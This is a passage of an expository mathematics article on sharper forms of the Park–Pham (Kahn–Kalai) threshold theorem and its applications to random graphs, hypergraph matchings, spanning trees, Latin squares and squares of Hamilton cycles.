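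## Sharper forms of the theorem and where it stops, 2022–2026

With K = 11,300, the theorem's upper bound on p_c for the 1,000 blocks of 100 elements is about 780, which is uninformative because a probability never exceeds 1. By June 2023 other mathematicians had lowered this bound to 0.36, while the true threshold is 0.070. They had also extended the theorem to success probabilities close to 1 and to elements with unequal probabilities.

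### Why the constant is close to 4

The papers with the improved constants use base-2 logarithms, written log₂ here. Replacing log₂ ℓ with the natural logarithm of ℓ multiplies the constant in front by about 1.44.

Suppose that each round draws a random set of density λp and cuts the maximum size of the sets from k to δk. By the key lemma, the large fragments then cost at most 2^k · λ^(−δk) on average. For large k this is small only if λ exceeds 2^(1/δ). Getting from ℓ elements to less than one takes about log₂ ℓ / log₂(1/δ) rounds, so for large ℓ the total density is about

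2^(1/δ) / log₂(1/δ) · p log₂ ℓ.

For Park and Pham's δ = 0.9, the coefficient is 14.2. Halving the sets in each round gives exactly 4. The minimum, about 3.998 at δ ≈ 0.492, is the constant Tran and Vu obtained, and it corresponds to K ≈ 5.77 with natural logarithms. Most of the original 11,300 came from using λ = 1024 in every round, although only the last rounds, where the sets are small, need a λ well above 2^(1/δ).

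In their one-page proof, Tran and Vu also replaced the rounds with an induction on ℓ, which avoids following a member of H from round to round. Let f(H) be the lowest cost of any cover of H at p, and let N be the number of elements of X. They prove that if f(H) is at least 1/2 − 2^(−ℓ−2), then a random set of L p N log₂(ℓ+1) elements contains a member of H with probability at least 2/3 + 2^(−ℓ−2), where L is a constant. For ℓ = 0, the only possible member of H is the empty set, which every set contains. For larger ℓ, they draw one random set W. A cover of the large fragments and a cover of the small ones together cover H, so f of the small fragments is at least f(H) minus the cost of covering the large ones. By the key lemma, this cost is at most 2^(−ℓ−2) for nearly every W. The small fragments have at most 0.9ℓ elements, so the induction hypothesis applies to them. The margin 2^(−ℓ−2) is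 larger for smaller ℓ, which makes up for both the decrease in f and the few sets W for which the lemma's bound fails.

The constant 3.998 comes with a large additive term. Park and Vondrák estimate that their own bounds, which have slightly larger constants, are better until ℓ exceeds 2^1,000,000. Their proof halves the sets in each round, so ⌊log₂(2ℓ)⌋ rounds are enough (⌊ ⌋ means rounding down). With λ = 4.5 throughout, they get

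p_c ≤ 4.5 q log₂(2ℓ).

They can also use λ = 4 in the early rounds and λ = 5 in the last seven, which gives 4⌊log₂(2ℓ)⌋ + 7. The earlier bound, 4.5⌊log₂(2ℓ)⌋, is smaller for ℓ below 8,192, the new one is smaller from 16,384 on, and the two are equal in between. They think that getting well below 4 would take a new idea. For the blocks, p_c/q grows like log ℓ, so K cannot be below 1 with natural logarithms. The best constant for large ℓ is therefore between 1 and 5.77.

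### Cloning the elements

A bound such as K q log ℓ can exceed 1. Przybyłowski and Riordan (2023), in *Thresholds and Expectation Thresholds for Larger p*, prove a version that cannot:

p_c ≤ 1 − e^(−K q log ℓ).

They replace each element of X with k copies and treat the element as present if at least one copy is. If each copy appears with probability p′, the element appears with probability 1 − (1−p′)^k. The threshold of the cloned family is therefore the value of p′ for which p_c = 1 − (1−p′)^k, and the family's largest minimal elements still have size ℓ.

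The new step is to prove that cloning divides q by exactly k. In one direction, take a cover of the original family and replace each set S in it with the k^|S| sets that contain one copy of each element of S. At density q/k, these sets have total weight k^|S| (q/k)^|S| = q^|S|, which is the weight of S at density q. In the other direction, take any cover of the cloned family and choose one copy of each element at random. The sets in the cover that consist only of chosen copies form a cover of the original family. Each set S in the cloned cover survives with probability at most k^(−|S|), which cancels the factor k^|S| by which its weight rises when the density goes from q/k to q. The new cover's expected weight is therefore at most the old cover's weight, so some choice of copies gives a cover that weighs no more than the old one.

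The Park–Pham theorem now gives p′ ≤ K (q/k) log ℓ, and letting k tend to infinity gives the new bound. Przybyłowski and Riordan doubt that the new bound will have applications. A p-random subset contains any given minimal element with probability at least p^ℓ, so p_c is at most 2^(−1/ℓ). Keith Frankston pointed out to them that this trivial bound is better when Kq ≥ 1 and ℓ ≥ 3, with the logarithm in the new bound taken to base 2.

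For the blocks, the exponential form does help a little. Combined with whichever of Park and Vondrák's bounds is smaller, it gives the following for blocks of 100 elements:

| Number of blocks (= ℓ) | p_c | Upper bound | Upper bound divided by p_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.155 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.070 | 0.362 | 5.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.132 | 0.581 | 4.4 |

For 1,000 blocks, the linear bound is 4.5 × 10 × 0.00999 ≈ 0.45. The linear bound exceeds 1 from about 8.4 million blocks on. At that size, p_c is still only about 0.15, and the exponential form gives 0.64.

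### Success probabilities close to 1

One can raise the probability of success from 1/2 to 1 − ε by taking the union of about log₂(1/ε) independent random sets, as in the proof of the Bollobás–Thomason theorem, but the required density is then of order q log ℓ · log(1/ε). Bell replaces the product of the two logarithms with their sum by proving that a p-random subset has the property with probability at least 1 − ε when p is 48 q log₂(ℓ/ε). Park and Pham's original argument requires a density of order q(log ℓ + ε^(−c)) with c about 2, which is far larger than Bell's when ε is small.

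Bell repeats only the rounds that fail. A round fails if its large fragments cost more than twice the bound on their average cost. By Markov's inequality, each round fails with probability below 1/2, whatever happened before it. After a failure, the next round uses the same size limit. In every run, the fragments from successful rounds cost less than 1/2 in total, so they can never cover H. Hence the random set contains a member of H as soon as ⌊log₂ ℓ⌋ + 1 rounds have succeeded, and 6⌊log₂(ℓ/ε)⌋ rounds almost always include that many successes.

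The form of the bound is the best possible. With 1,000 blocks of 100 elements, a random set needs a density of 0.129 to hit every block with probability 99.9%, and q log(ℓ/ε) is 0.138. But with Bell's constant of 48, the bound for these blocks is 9.6, which is uninformative because a density cannot exceed 1.

### A different probability for each element

In many networks some connections are likelier than others. Park and Vondrák let each element x have its own probability q_x, so that a set S costs the product of q_x over the elements x in S. Suppose that every cover of H costs more than 1/2 and that no member of H has more than ℓ elements. Then a random set that includes each x independently with probability

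p_x = 1 − (1−q_x)^(4⌊log₂(2ℓ)⌋ + 7)

contains a member of H with probability above 1/2. This is the same as taking the union of 4⌊log₂(2ℓ)⌋ + 7 independent random sets, each of which includes x with probability q_x.

Only one step of the proof changes. W includes each element independently, as in Filmus's version of the count, but now x has probability r_x = 1 − (1−q_x)^λ. When the count passes from W to Z = W ∪ T, each element x of T contributes the factor

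q_x (1−r_x)/r_x,

which is at most 1/λ for every value of q_x. The product is therefore at most λ^(−|T|), as before. That T lies inside every member of H contained in Z has nothing to do with probabilities, so the rest of the argument stays the same.

Suppose, for example, that 500 blocks have 100 elements each and another 500 have 10. Let q_x be 1 divided by the size of the block containing x. As with equal blocks, choosing one element at random from each block shows that every cover has cost at least 1. With 4.5⌊log₂(2ℓ)⌋ = 45 as the exponent, probabilities of 0.364 in the large blocks and 0.991 in the small ones are enough. In fact, 0.070 and 0.517 already give an even chance of hitting every block. If all elements had the same probability, it would have to be about as high as the small blocks require, even in the large blocks.

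When each element has its own probability, there is no single threshold. De Silva and Gao (2026), in *Non-uniform Kahn-Kalai, spread, variants, and applications*, consider the set of all probability assignments at which the property has probability exactly 1/2. Multiplying every probability by a large factor makes the property likely, and dividing by a large factor makes it unlikely. Two assignments in this set need not be comparable, because one may have higher probabilities for some elements and lower ones for others.

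They also define spread for unequal probabilities, requiring that a random member of the family contain any fixed set S with probability at most twice the product of q_x over the elements x of S. They then derive a simple sufficient condition for perfect matchings. The n vertices are divided into groups, and the probability of an edge depends only on the groups of its two endpoints. An auxiliary graph joins two vertices if their edge probability is at least α log n divided by the size of the larger of their groups. If this auxiliary graph has a perfect matching for some α that tends to infinity with n, the random graph has one with probability tending to 1.

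The converse can fail badly. One example has 499 vertices in one group and 501 in another, with every edge that touches the smaller group present. A perfect matching exists exactly when at least one edge joins two vertices in the larger group, because the other 499 vertices in that group can then pair off with the smaller one. This has probability 1/2 when the edge probability inside the larger group is about 5.5×10^-6, but the auxiliary graph has no edges inside that group until the probability reaches α × 0.014. De Silva and Gao prove that the converse holds for some networks whose vertices have one of two expected degrees.

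### When the upper bound is above 1

Christopherson and Baretz (2024), in *When Do the Kahn-Kalai Bounds Provide Nontrivial Information?*, note that p_c is always below 1, so the linear upper bound adds information only if K q log ℓ < 1. For a sequence of families, they require this for all large n.

The bound is trivial if F has a single minimal element S. The cover {S} then gives q = p_c = 2^(−1/|S|), which is at least 1/2, so K q log₂ ℓ is at least 1 for any K ≥ 2. The same happens whenever all minimal elements share an element x, because {x} alone covers F and the random set contains x with probability p, so q is at least 1/2.

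More generally, if d nonempty sets cover F, then q is at least 1/(2d). As ℓ tends to infinity, the bound can stay below 1 only if q tends to 0, and hence d tends to infinity. So once n is large enough, deleting a fixed number of minimal elements cannot leave the rest with a common element. The theorem is therefore useful only for families with many minimal elements that are well spread out.

Christopherson and Baretz call the information "asymptotically perfect" if the length of the interval from q to K q log ℓ tends to 0, which happens exactly when q log ℓ does. The ratio of the interval's endpoints can still grow. In their example, connectedness of G(n,p), they take d to be n^(n−2), the number of spanning trees, but d is at most n−1 because the n−1 edges at one vertex form a cover. Their conclusion still holds because a uniformly random spanning tree contains any s given edges with probability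 at most (2/n)^s. So q is below 2/n, and the upper bound is of order (log n)/n, which tends to 0.

### Two families with nearly the same q

Even when the upper bound is nontrivial, p_c can lie anywhere between q and that bound, and q and ℓ alone do not determine where. Kahn and Kalai already had examples at both ends. The threshold for containing a fixed graph is near q, and the threshold for a perfect matching is a logarithmic factor higher. Stronger assumptions on the family sometimes remove the logarithm.

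A second property of subsets of the same 100,000 elements shows this. A subset has the property if it contains at least 1,000 elements, and ℓ is 1,000, as it is for the 1,000 blocks of 100 elements. A random set of exactly 1,000 elements contains a given S with probability at most 0.01^|S|, so q is below 0.01 here too. Counting all sets of 1,000 elements shows that q is at least 0.0037.

| | Every block hit | At least 1,000 elements |
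|---|---|---|
| q | 0.0100 | between 0.0037 and 0.0100 |
| p_c | 0.070 | 0.010 |
| Density at which the probability is 1% | 0.052 | 0.0093 |
| Density at which the probability is 99% | 0.109 | 0.0108 |

As the number and size of the blocks increase, the two values of q stay within a factor of about e of each other, while the ratio of the two thresholds grows like the logarithm of the number of blocks.

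The last two rows concern the width of the transition, which the Park–Pham theorem does not determine. As the probability of the property rises from 1% to 99%, the density rises by about 80% of p_c for the blocks but by only about 15% for the other property. Perkins points to general theorems by Friedgut, Bourgain and Hatami for deciding whether a threshold is sharp. Roughly, they imply that a threshold is sharp unless a few elements or a small substructure essentially decide whether the property holds. Perkins knows of no general principle for finding the exact order of the width.

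Finding q can also be difficult. De Silva and Gao still consider good upper bounds on it very hard to find. This is a judgement from experience, not a theorem about computational complexity. Most people get an upper bound from a spread measure.

### Edges that depend on each other

The theorem assumes that elements appear independently. In a graph chosen uniformly from all graphs in which every vertex has exactly d neighbours, the edges depend on each other, and the estimate for G(n,p) can be far too high. For d = 3 and n even, such a graph has a perfect matching with probability tending to 1. G(n,p) needs an average degree of about log n, because below that it is likely to have isolated vertices, which a 3-regular graph cannot have.

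When vertices can have different prescribed degrees, a threshold may not exist, because raising the degrees does not always amount to adding edges to the old random graph. De Silva and Gao get around the dependence between edges by embedding a random graph with independent edges in the one with prescribed degrees. Their method requires every degree to be much larger than log n, so it does not cover d = 3.

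### Decreasing properties

A property is decreasing if removing elements never destroys it, as with having no triangle. The probability of such a property falls as p rises, and its threshold is again the p at which this probability equals 1/2. So being triangle-free has the same threshold as containing a triangle, about 1.61/n. Kahn and Bhargav Narayanan discussed whether an estimate from expected counts is always close to the threshold for decreasing properties too.

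One can bound the probability of a decreasing property, such as being triangle-free, from above by listing graphs J such that every triangle-free graph is a subgraph of at least one of them. If a graph J lacks h of the possible edges, G(n,p) is a subgraph of J with probability (1−p)^h. If these probabilities add up to at most 1/2, then G(n,p) is triangle-free with probability at most 1/2, so p is at least the threshold. The counterpart of q is the smallest p for which some list meets this condition. Unlike q, it is an upper bound on p_c. Assigning weights to the graphs in the list gives a counterpart of q_f, which lies between p_c and the counterpart of q.

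In *Down-set thresholds* (2021), Gunby, He and Narayanan proved that both estimates are at least of order 1/√n and at most of order √((log n)/n). The true threshold is of order 1/n, so both estimates exceed it by a factor of at least order √n, which grows faster than any power of log n.

Taking complements turns triangle-freeness, a decreasing property, into an increasing one, but the Park–Pham theorem then holds trivially. If the decreasing property has threshold p_c and expectation threshold q, the increasing one has threshold 1 − p_c and expectation threshold 1 − q. Both of these are close to 1, so the theorem gives no information about the ratio of q to p_c.

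The lower bound of order 1/√n relies on triangle-free graphs that look much like random graphs of that density. *Note on down-set thresholds* (Warnke, 2023) replaced the original proof's delicate estimates for triangles with a shorter argument. Let p = c/√n with c small. G(n,p) has about n²p/2 edges and n³p³/6 triangles, or only about c²/3 triangles per edge. Choose a largest possible collection of triangles in which no two share an edge, and delete all their edges. The remaining graph G is triangle-free, because any triangle left over could have been added to the collection.

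For each graph J on a proposed list, let H be the graph formed by the h edges that J lacks. G is a subgraph of J only if G contains no edge of H. G(n,p) contains about hp edges of H, and at least hp/2 of them except with probability e^(−hp/8). At most hn possible triangles use an edge of H, and each is present with probability p³, so at most about c²hp of them appear. Because the chosen triangles share no edges, the probability that any particular collection of m of them is present is p^(3m). Summing over all such collections shows that more than hp/9 chosen triangles touch H with probability at most e^(−hp/9). Each deletes at most three edges, so normally at least hp/2 − hp/3 = hp/6 edges of H survive, and G is not a subgraph of J.

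If the terms e^(−hp/12), one for each J, add up to at most 1/2, the failure probabilities for all the graphs J add up to less than 1. Some triangle-free G then escapes every graph on the list. For a valid list, the terms must therefore add up to more than 1/2 at density p/12, which is still of order 1/√n. With Warnke's constants, the resulting bound exceeds 1.61/n only for graphs with at least about three million vertices, but the ratio between the two bounds grows like √n.

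The upper bound uses a theorem of Ajtai, Komlós and Szemerédi: every triangle-free graph on n vertices has a set of s vertices with no edges between them, where s is of order √(n log n). We therefore get a valid list by taking, for each set of s vertices, the graph with every edge except those inside the set. The list has at most n^s graphs, and each lacks s(s−1)/2 edges, so the expected number of listed graphs that contain the random graph G(n,p) becomes small once p is somewhat above 2(log n)/s.

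Warnke's argument works for every forbidden graph that has a vertex with at least two neighbours. If the forbidden graph is K4, the threshold is of order n^(−2/3), but the estimates are at least of order n^(−2/5). One can locate these thresholds by considering the opposite property, since containing a K4 is increasing and the Park–Pham theorem applies to it.

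## Thresholds located with these theorems

To locate a threshold with either theorem, one first needs an upper bound on q or q_f for the family. In practice this bound comes from a spread measure: one chooses a random member of the family, such as a random perfect matching, and shows that it contains any fixed set S of elements with probability at most a^|S|. The threshold is then at most K a log ℓ. The lower bound usually comes from an obstacle, such as an isolated vertex, that remains likely until p reaches the same order.

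This recipe needs only the fractional theorem, because a spread measure bounds q only through q_f. By duality, the smallest a for which a family carries an a-spread measure lies between q_f and 2q_f, so this method cannot detect a large gap between q and q_f. The 2022 theorem would give a better order of magnitude only if q were much smaller than q_f and someone could prove it by directly ruling out ordinary covers. Perkins knew of no such case in 2024 and asked whether any application needs the full theorem. In these problems, the 2022 theorem's main practical benefits are its shorter proof and the better constants that followed from it.

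### Perfect matchings in hypergraphs

Shamir's problem took almost thirty years to solve, but these theorems now give a proof of about a page. Let n be a multiple of k, and choose a perfect matching M of the complete k-uniform hypergraph on n vertices uniformly at random. As before, C(a,b) is the number of b-element subsets of an a-element set.

Fix s disjoint k-sets, and let v be a vertex of the first one. M has exactly one edge at v, and by symmetry this edge is equally likely to be any of the C(n−1,k−1) k-sets that contain v. So M contains the first set with probability 1/C(n−1,k−1). Given that it does, the rest of M is a uniformly random perfect matching of the other n−k vertices, so it contains the second set with probability 1/C(n−k−1,k−1), and so on. M therefore contains all s sets with probability

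1 / [C(n−1,k−1) · C(n−k−1,k−1) ··· C(n−(s−1)k−1,k−1)].

Each factor in the denominator is smaller than the one before, so their geometric mean is lowest when s = n/k. In that case the denominator is the number of perfect matchings, n!/((k!)^(n/k) (n/k)!), and Stirling's formula shows that the geometric mean is at least (n/e)^(k−1)/(k−1)!. The probability is therefore at most a^s, where

a = (k−1)! (e/n)^(k−1).

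If two of the fixed sets overlap, the probability is 0. So the uniform distribution is a-spread, and since ℓ = n/k, the fractional theorem gives

p_c ≤ K (k−1)! e^(k−1) n^(−k+1) log n.

The lower bound comes from isolated vertices, whose expected number is about n exp(−p n^(k−1)/(k−1)!). This number tends to infinity if p is (1−ε)(k−1)! n^(−k+1) log n for some fixed ε > 0, and a short variance calculation shows that an isolated vertex is then likely to exist. The threshold is therefore of order n^(−k+1) log n, as Johansson, Kahn and Vu proved in 2008.

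The short proof loses a constant factor. For a random hypergraph whose edges are triples of 999,999 vertices, the proof with Park and Vondrák's constants guarantees an even chance of a perfect matching once the average vertex lies in about 610 edges. The true figure is about 14. Unlike the 2008 proof, the short proof also doesn't estimate the number of perfect matchings.

The same computation also gives the order of the minimum total cost in an assignment problem. Suppose n workers, n machines and n tasks must be combined into n triples, and each possible triple has an independent random cost between 0 and 1. A worker's cheapest triple costs about 1/n², so the total is at least of order 1/n. Frieze and Sorkin had an upper bound of order (log n)/n. Frankston and colleagues removed the logarithm with their theorem on the lightest member of a spread family, which bounds the total by a constant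 times aℓ. Here a = (e/n)² and ℓ = n, so the upper bound is of order 1/n, matching the lower bound.

### Spanning trees, one at a time

In the 1990s Kahn conjectured that for every Δ there is a constant C such that G(n, C(log n)/n) is likely to contain any given tree with n vertices and maximum degree at most Δ. Krivelevich proved that an average degree of n^ε is enough for any fixed ε > 0, and Montgomery then lowered this to order (log n)⁵. Others had proved the conjecture for special classes of trees, such as those in which a constant fraction of the vertices are leaves.

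To prove the conjecture by spread, we choose a copy of the tree T by permuting its vertices at random, and bound the probability that it contains a fixed set S of edges. Equivalently, we can keep T in place and move S at random. We can assume that S has no cycle, since otherwise no copy of T contains it. If S has s edges and c components, it has v = s + c vertices. Each component has at least one edge, so c ≤ s and v ≤ 2s.

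How many placements put all the edges of S on edges of T? One vertex of each component can go anywhere, which gives at most n^c choices. Every other vertex has to go next to a vertex already placed, which leaves at most Δ choices for each of the s remaining vertices. The total number of placements is n(n−1)···(n−v+1), which is at least (n/e)^v. The probability is therefore at most

n^c Δ^s (e/n)^v = e^v (Δ/n)^s ≤ (e²Δ/n)^s.

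So p_c is at most K e² Δ (log n)/n. The lower bound of order (log n)/n again comes from isolated vertices. Frankston and colleagues extended the argument to trees in hypergraphs and used a similar one to prove a new upper bound on the threshold for every spanning graph of bounded degree.

### Why all the trees at once are harder

Montgomery had already proved more than Kahn's conjecture in *Spanning trees in random graphs* (2018). For a suitable constant C depending on Δ, the random graph G(n, C(log n)/n) is likely to contain every tree with n vertices and maximum degree at most Δ simultaneously. The best earlier bound on the edge probability needed for all these trees at once was slightly above n^(−1/2) (log n)³.

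This does not follow from the result for single trees. At p = C(log n)/n, a given vertex is isolated with probability about n^(−C), so each spanning tree is missing with at least that probability. For Δ ≥ 3 the number of different trees grows exponentially with n, so the sum of their failure probabilities is far above 1, even though most of these failures may happen in the same few graphs.

One could instead apply the fractional theorem to the property of containing all the trees, which is also increasing. This would require a spread measure on graphs that contain every such tree, and Frankston and colleagues note that one would first need to understand these graphs better.

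Montgomery's proof uses Krivelevich's observation that, for any k > 2, a tree on n vertices has at least n/(4k) leaves or at least n/(4k) disjoint bare paths of length k, which are paths with no branches at their inner vertices. The proof removes leaves or bare paths from the tree, embeds the rest, and then fits the removed parts onto exactly the remaining vertices. It has four cases, depending on the length of the bare paths.

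Montgomery expected that C need not depend on Δ. Cohen Antonir, Lichev and Zhukovskii (2026) proved this in *Universality in random graphs via optimal linking systems*. A key step is to find a structure in the random graph that can join two lists of vertices by disjoint paths, whichever way the vertices are paired. The paths have length of order (log n)/(log log n), the shortest possible up to a constant factor.

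The spread argument cannot give a constant independent of Δ, even for a single tree. If every inner vertex of a long path has Δ−2 leaves attached, q is of order Δ/n, because swapping leaves at the same vertex gives the same copy, which reduces the number of copies. The upper bound K q log ℓ is then of order Δ(log n)/n, although for fixed Δ and large n the threshold is at most an absolute constant times (log n)/n.

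### Latin squares and Steiner triple systems

The uniform distribution is easy to analyse for matchings and trees, but not for Latin squares. A Latin square of order n is an n×n grid filled with n symbols so that each row and column contains every symbol once. Suppose each symbol is independently available in each cell with probability p. In 2006 Johansson asked how large p must be for the available symbols to allow a Latin square.

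Every cell must have an available symbol, and every symbol must be available somewhere in each row and column. Each of these 3n² requirements fails with probability about e^(−np), so they are all likely to hold only once np reaches about 2 log n. For n = 1,000, this means about 15 available symbols per cell.

A Steiner triple system is a collection of triples from n points in which every pair of points lies in exactly one triple. Such systems exist exactly when n leaves remainder 1 or 3 when divided by 6. If each triple is present with probability p, some pair is likely to lie in no triple until p reaches about 2(log n)/n. So both problems have a lower bound of order (log n)/n.

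An upper bound of the same order needs an O(1/n)-spread measure. The uniform distribution on Steiner triple systems is the natural candidate, but their number is known only to be ((1+o(1))n/e²)^(n²/6). To bound the spread, one divides the number of systems that contain S by the number of all systems and takes the |S|-th root. A 1% error in the base then becomes a factor of 1.01^(n²/(6|S|)), which is more than ten million for n = 999 and |S| = 100. In 2026 Kelly described the conjecture that the uniform distribution is about (e²/n)-spread as wide open.

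The fractional theorem allows any distribution, however, so one can design one that is easier to analyse. In 2022 Sah, Sawhney and Simkin used such a distribution to show that the threshold is at most n^(−1+o(1)). Kang, Kelly, Kühn, Methuku and Osthus improved the upper bound to order (log n)²/n in *Thresholds for Latin squares and Steiner triple systems* (2022). In December 2022, Jain and Pham, in *Optimal thresholds for Latin squares, Steiner Triple Systems, and edge colorings*, and Keevash, in *The optimal edge-colouring threshold*, independently improved it to the optimal order, (log n)/n.

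Jain and Pham treat the rows and columns as the two sides of a complete bipartite graph. The cells are its edges, and a Latin square splits these edges into n perfect matchings, one for each symbol. They split the graph at random into a fixed number of subgraphs in which all vertices have the same degree, then repeat this on each subgraph until the degrees are at most a constant D. Any fixed set of s edges lands in s prescribed subgraphs with probability at most (O(D)/n)^s. A bipartite graph with all degrees equal always splits into perfect matchings, so they can finish by splitting each remaining subgraph into matchings in any way. Since D is a constant, the resulting random Latin square is O(1/n)-spread.

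Kang and colleagues had stopped at degrees of order log n, which is why their bound has the additional logarithm. Below that, a random split almost certainly gives some vertex a degree far from the average. Jain and Pham therefore condition on the unlikely event that every vertex has nearly the right degree. The Lovász local lemma, a tool for avoiding many rare, mostly independent events, shows that this event is possible. Conditioning on it could ruin the spread, but a refined form of the lemma shows that it hardly changes the probabilities needed in the proof. Keevash instead uses a random greedy process with carefully chosen constraints. For the final step, Jain and Pham cite the 2022 theorem and Keevash cites the fractional one, though either theorem would work in both proofs.

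The problem is open for larger blocks. If every pair of points must lie in exactly one set of size k, the conjectured threshold is of order n^(−(k−2)) log n. Kelly reports a bound of n^(−(k−6)/2) from work with Delcourt and Postle. For k = 10, the conjectured threshold is of order n^(−8) log n, and the bound is n^(−2).

### Colouring the edges of a random hypergraph

The fractional theorem can also be used as a step in proving results that are not about thresholds. Suppose that each trio among n people has a meeting with probability p, and nobody can attend two meetings at once. There must be at least as many time slots as the busiest person has meetings. Chatterjee, Ferber and colleagues (2026), in *Almost every 3-uniform hypergraph is Class 1*, proved that this number is enough, with probability tending to 1 as n grows, if p lies between n^(−2/3−1/200) and 0.99. For p = 1/2, the best earlier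 bound allowed somewhat more than n^(3/2) additional slots.

Chatterjee and colleagues reveal the random meetings in batches and cover almost all of them with perfect matchings, each of which fills one slot. Each new batch has to complete the meetings left over from the previous one to perfect matchings. The completions must also use all pairs of people about equally often, or later steps fail. They show that most possible completions have this property, then apply the fractional theorem to only those completions to show that the new batch is likely to contain one.

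Discarding a minority of the structures turns an a-spread distribution into one that is at worst (2a)-spread, so one can often require additional properties of the structure without changing the order of the bound.

The result does not extend to meetings of four or more people. If n is not a multiple of k, every slot leaves someone out, so the number of slots exceeds the average number of meetings per person by a factor of at least 1 + 1/n. This excess is smaller than the amount by which the busiest person's number of meetings exceeds the average when k = 3, but larger when k ≥ 4 and p is not too small.

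### When the logarithm disappears

The square of a Hamilton cycle consists of a Hamilton cycle and all edges between vertices two steps apart on it. It has 2n edges, and the expected number of copies in G(n,p) is (n−1)! p^(2n)/2, which becomes large when p passes about √(e/n). With a million vertices, this value of p gives an average degree of about 1,650, so isolated vertices do not affect the threshold.

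Kühn and Osthus conjectured in 2012 that the threshold for the square of a Hamilton cycle is of order 1/√n. They proved an upper bound within a factor n^(o(1)) of this, and others reduced the factor to (log n)⁴, (log n)³ and then (log n)². The uniform distribution on copies of the square is about √(e/n)-spread, so the fractional theorem reduces the factor to log n. Kahn, Narayanan and Park removed the log n factor in *The threshold for the square of a Hamilton cycle* (2020).

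They noticed that most small sets of edges are much rarer than the spread condition requires. A random copy contains a given connected piece with v vertices with probability of order at most n^(−(v−1)), since once one vertex is in place the others must lie close to it on the cycle. Unless it goes all the way round the cycle, the piece has at most 2v−3 edges:

| Vertices in the piece | Most edges possible | Probability, up to a constant | Probability per edge (geometric mean) |
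|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | n^(−1) | n^(−1) |
| 3 | 3 | n^(−2) | n^(−0.67) |
| 4 | 5 | n^(−3) | n^(−0.60) |
| 10 | 17 | n^(−9) | n^(−0.53) |

A set of s ≤ n/3 edges with c components has probability at most B^s n^(−(s+c)/2) for some constant B. Each component contributes an extra factor of 1/√n, so only long connected pieces have probability close to n^(−1/2) per edge.

Each round in the proof of the fractional theorem requires a bound on the number of members that share at least j elements with a given member. Spread alone bounds this number by the product of a^j, the size of the family, and the number of ways to choose the j shared elements. The last factor is at most a constant to the power j only if j is a constant fraction of the member's size, so each round shrinks the missing part only by a constant factor.

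For the square of a Hamilton cycle, the additional factors compensate for most of these choices. A copy has at most (8e)^j C(4n,c) subgraphs with j edges and c components, and

C(4n,c) n^(−c/2) ≤ (4e√n/c)^c ≤ e^(4√n).

This is at most e^j when j ≥ 4√n. A single round of density C/√n, with C a large constant, therefore leaves fragments of at most 4√n edges for most copies. On a million vertices, that round reduces the number of missing edges from 2,000,000 to at most 4,000. Rounds that each shrink the fragments to 0.9 of their previous size would need 59 steps to do the same.

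A second round of density p = C/√n then finishes the proof by the second-moment method. Let Y be the number of fragments that the second random set contains. Pairs of fragments that share one edge contribute a term of order 1/C to Var(Y)/(E[Y])², because there are 4√n edges to share, another fragment contains a given one with probability of order 1/n, and sharing it multiplies the probability that both fragments appear by 1/p = √n/C. Larger overlaps also contribute at most order 1/C in total, so the second round fails with probability at most of order 1/C.

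For perfect matchings, the same calculation with m missing edges and density C/n gives a term of order m/C. This term is small only when m is much smaller than C, and reaching that point takes about log n rounds.

*A Smoother Notion of Spread Hypergraphs* (Spiro, 2021) gives a condition that covers both cases. Let H be a family of sets of size r₁, choose a decreasing sequence of sizes r₁ > r₂ > … > r_t > 1, and set r_(t+1) = 1. Let A be any set that lies in some member of H and has between r_(i+1) and r_i elements. The condition requires that, for each j ≥ r_(i+1), at most a^j |H| members of H share j or more elements with A. If this holds, a random set of density of order t·a is likely to contain a member of H.

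For the square of a Hamilton cycle, the sizes 2n, a constant times √n, and 1 are enough, so t = 2. Any a-spread family satisfies the condition with 4a in place of a if each size is at least half the one before. Then t is of order log ℓ, which recovers the fractional theorem for families of sets of equal size.

Espuny Díaz and Person (2021), in *Spanning F-cycles in random graphs*, used a related condition. In addition to spread, it requires a factor of ℓ^(−α) for each component of a small set of edges, and their proof then takes about 1/α rounds. One of their examples is a closed chain of four-cycles through all vertices, in which neighbouring four-cycles share an edge. Its threshold is of order n^(−2/3), whereas the fractional theorem had given n^(−2/3) log n.

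Kahn and colleagues conjectured that the expected number of copies also gives the right constant for the square, so that any density above (1+ε)√(e/n) is enough for large n. Their method seems unlikely to prove this. *Sharp thresholds for higher powers of Hamilton cycles in random graphs* (2025) proves the corresponding statement for the k-th power, which joins all vertices at most k steps apart on the cycle, for every k ≥ 4. The threshold is sharp and lies at (e/n)^(1/k), where the expected number of copies becomes large.

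## The second Kahn–Kalai conjecture, 2022–2026

The second Kahn–Kalai conjecture is that p_c(H) ≤ K p_E(H) log v_H for every graph H, where v_H is the number of vertices of H. Here p_E(H) is the smallest p at which every subgraph of H with at least one edge has an expected count of at least 1/2 in G(n,p).

The Park–Pham theorem does not settle the second conjecture, because its bound uses q, which could be much larger than p_E if some other cover gives a larger lower bound on the threshold than the copies of any single subgraph do. Dubroff and colleagues cite a remark by Keevash, Lifshitz, Long and Minzer that the conjecture was "widely open" even with n^(o(1)) in place of the logarithm.

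### Counting copies inside H

If H contains 100 copies of a smaller graph J, then any graph that contains H has at least 100 copies of J. By Markov's inequality, the probability that G(n,p) contains H is therefore at most 1/100 of the expected number of copies of J. The definition of p_E does not account for this, since it requires an expected count of 1/2 however often J occurs in H.

In *On the Second Kahn–Kalai Conjecture* (2022), Mossel, Niles-Weed and colleagues modified the definition accordingly. Their threshold is the smallest p at which, for every subgraph J of H with at least one edge, the expected number of copies of J in G(n,p) is at least half the number in H. It lies between p_E and p_c, and they proved that p_c is at most a constant times this threshold times the logarithm of the number of edges of H.

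Stars show the difference. A star with m leaves is one vertex joined to m others, so G(n,p) contains it when some vertex has at least m neighbours. Its subgraphs are smaller stars, and it contains a huge number of them. On a million vertices, the three quantities correspond to these average degrees:

| Leaves | p_E | Modified threshold | p_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 33 | 56 | 59 |
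| 1,000 | 364 | 840 | 855 |

For a star with 1,000 leaves, the best bound comes from stars with about 160 leaves. Counting these gives an estimate within 2% of the true threshold, while p_E is too low by a factor of 2.3. That factor approaches e ≈ 2.718 as the star grows, provided it uses only a small fraction of the vertices, so stars are consistent with the second conjecture.

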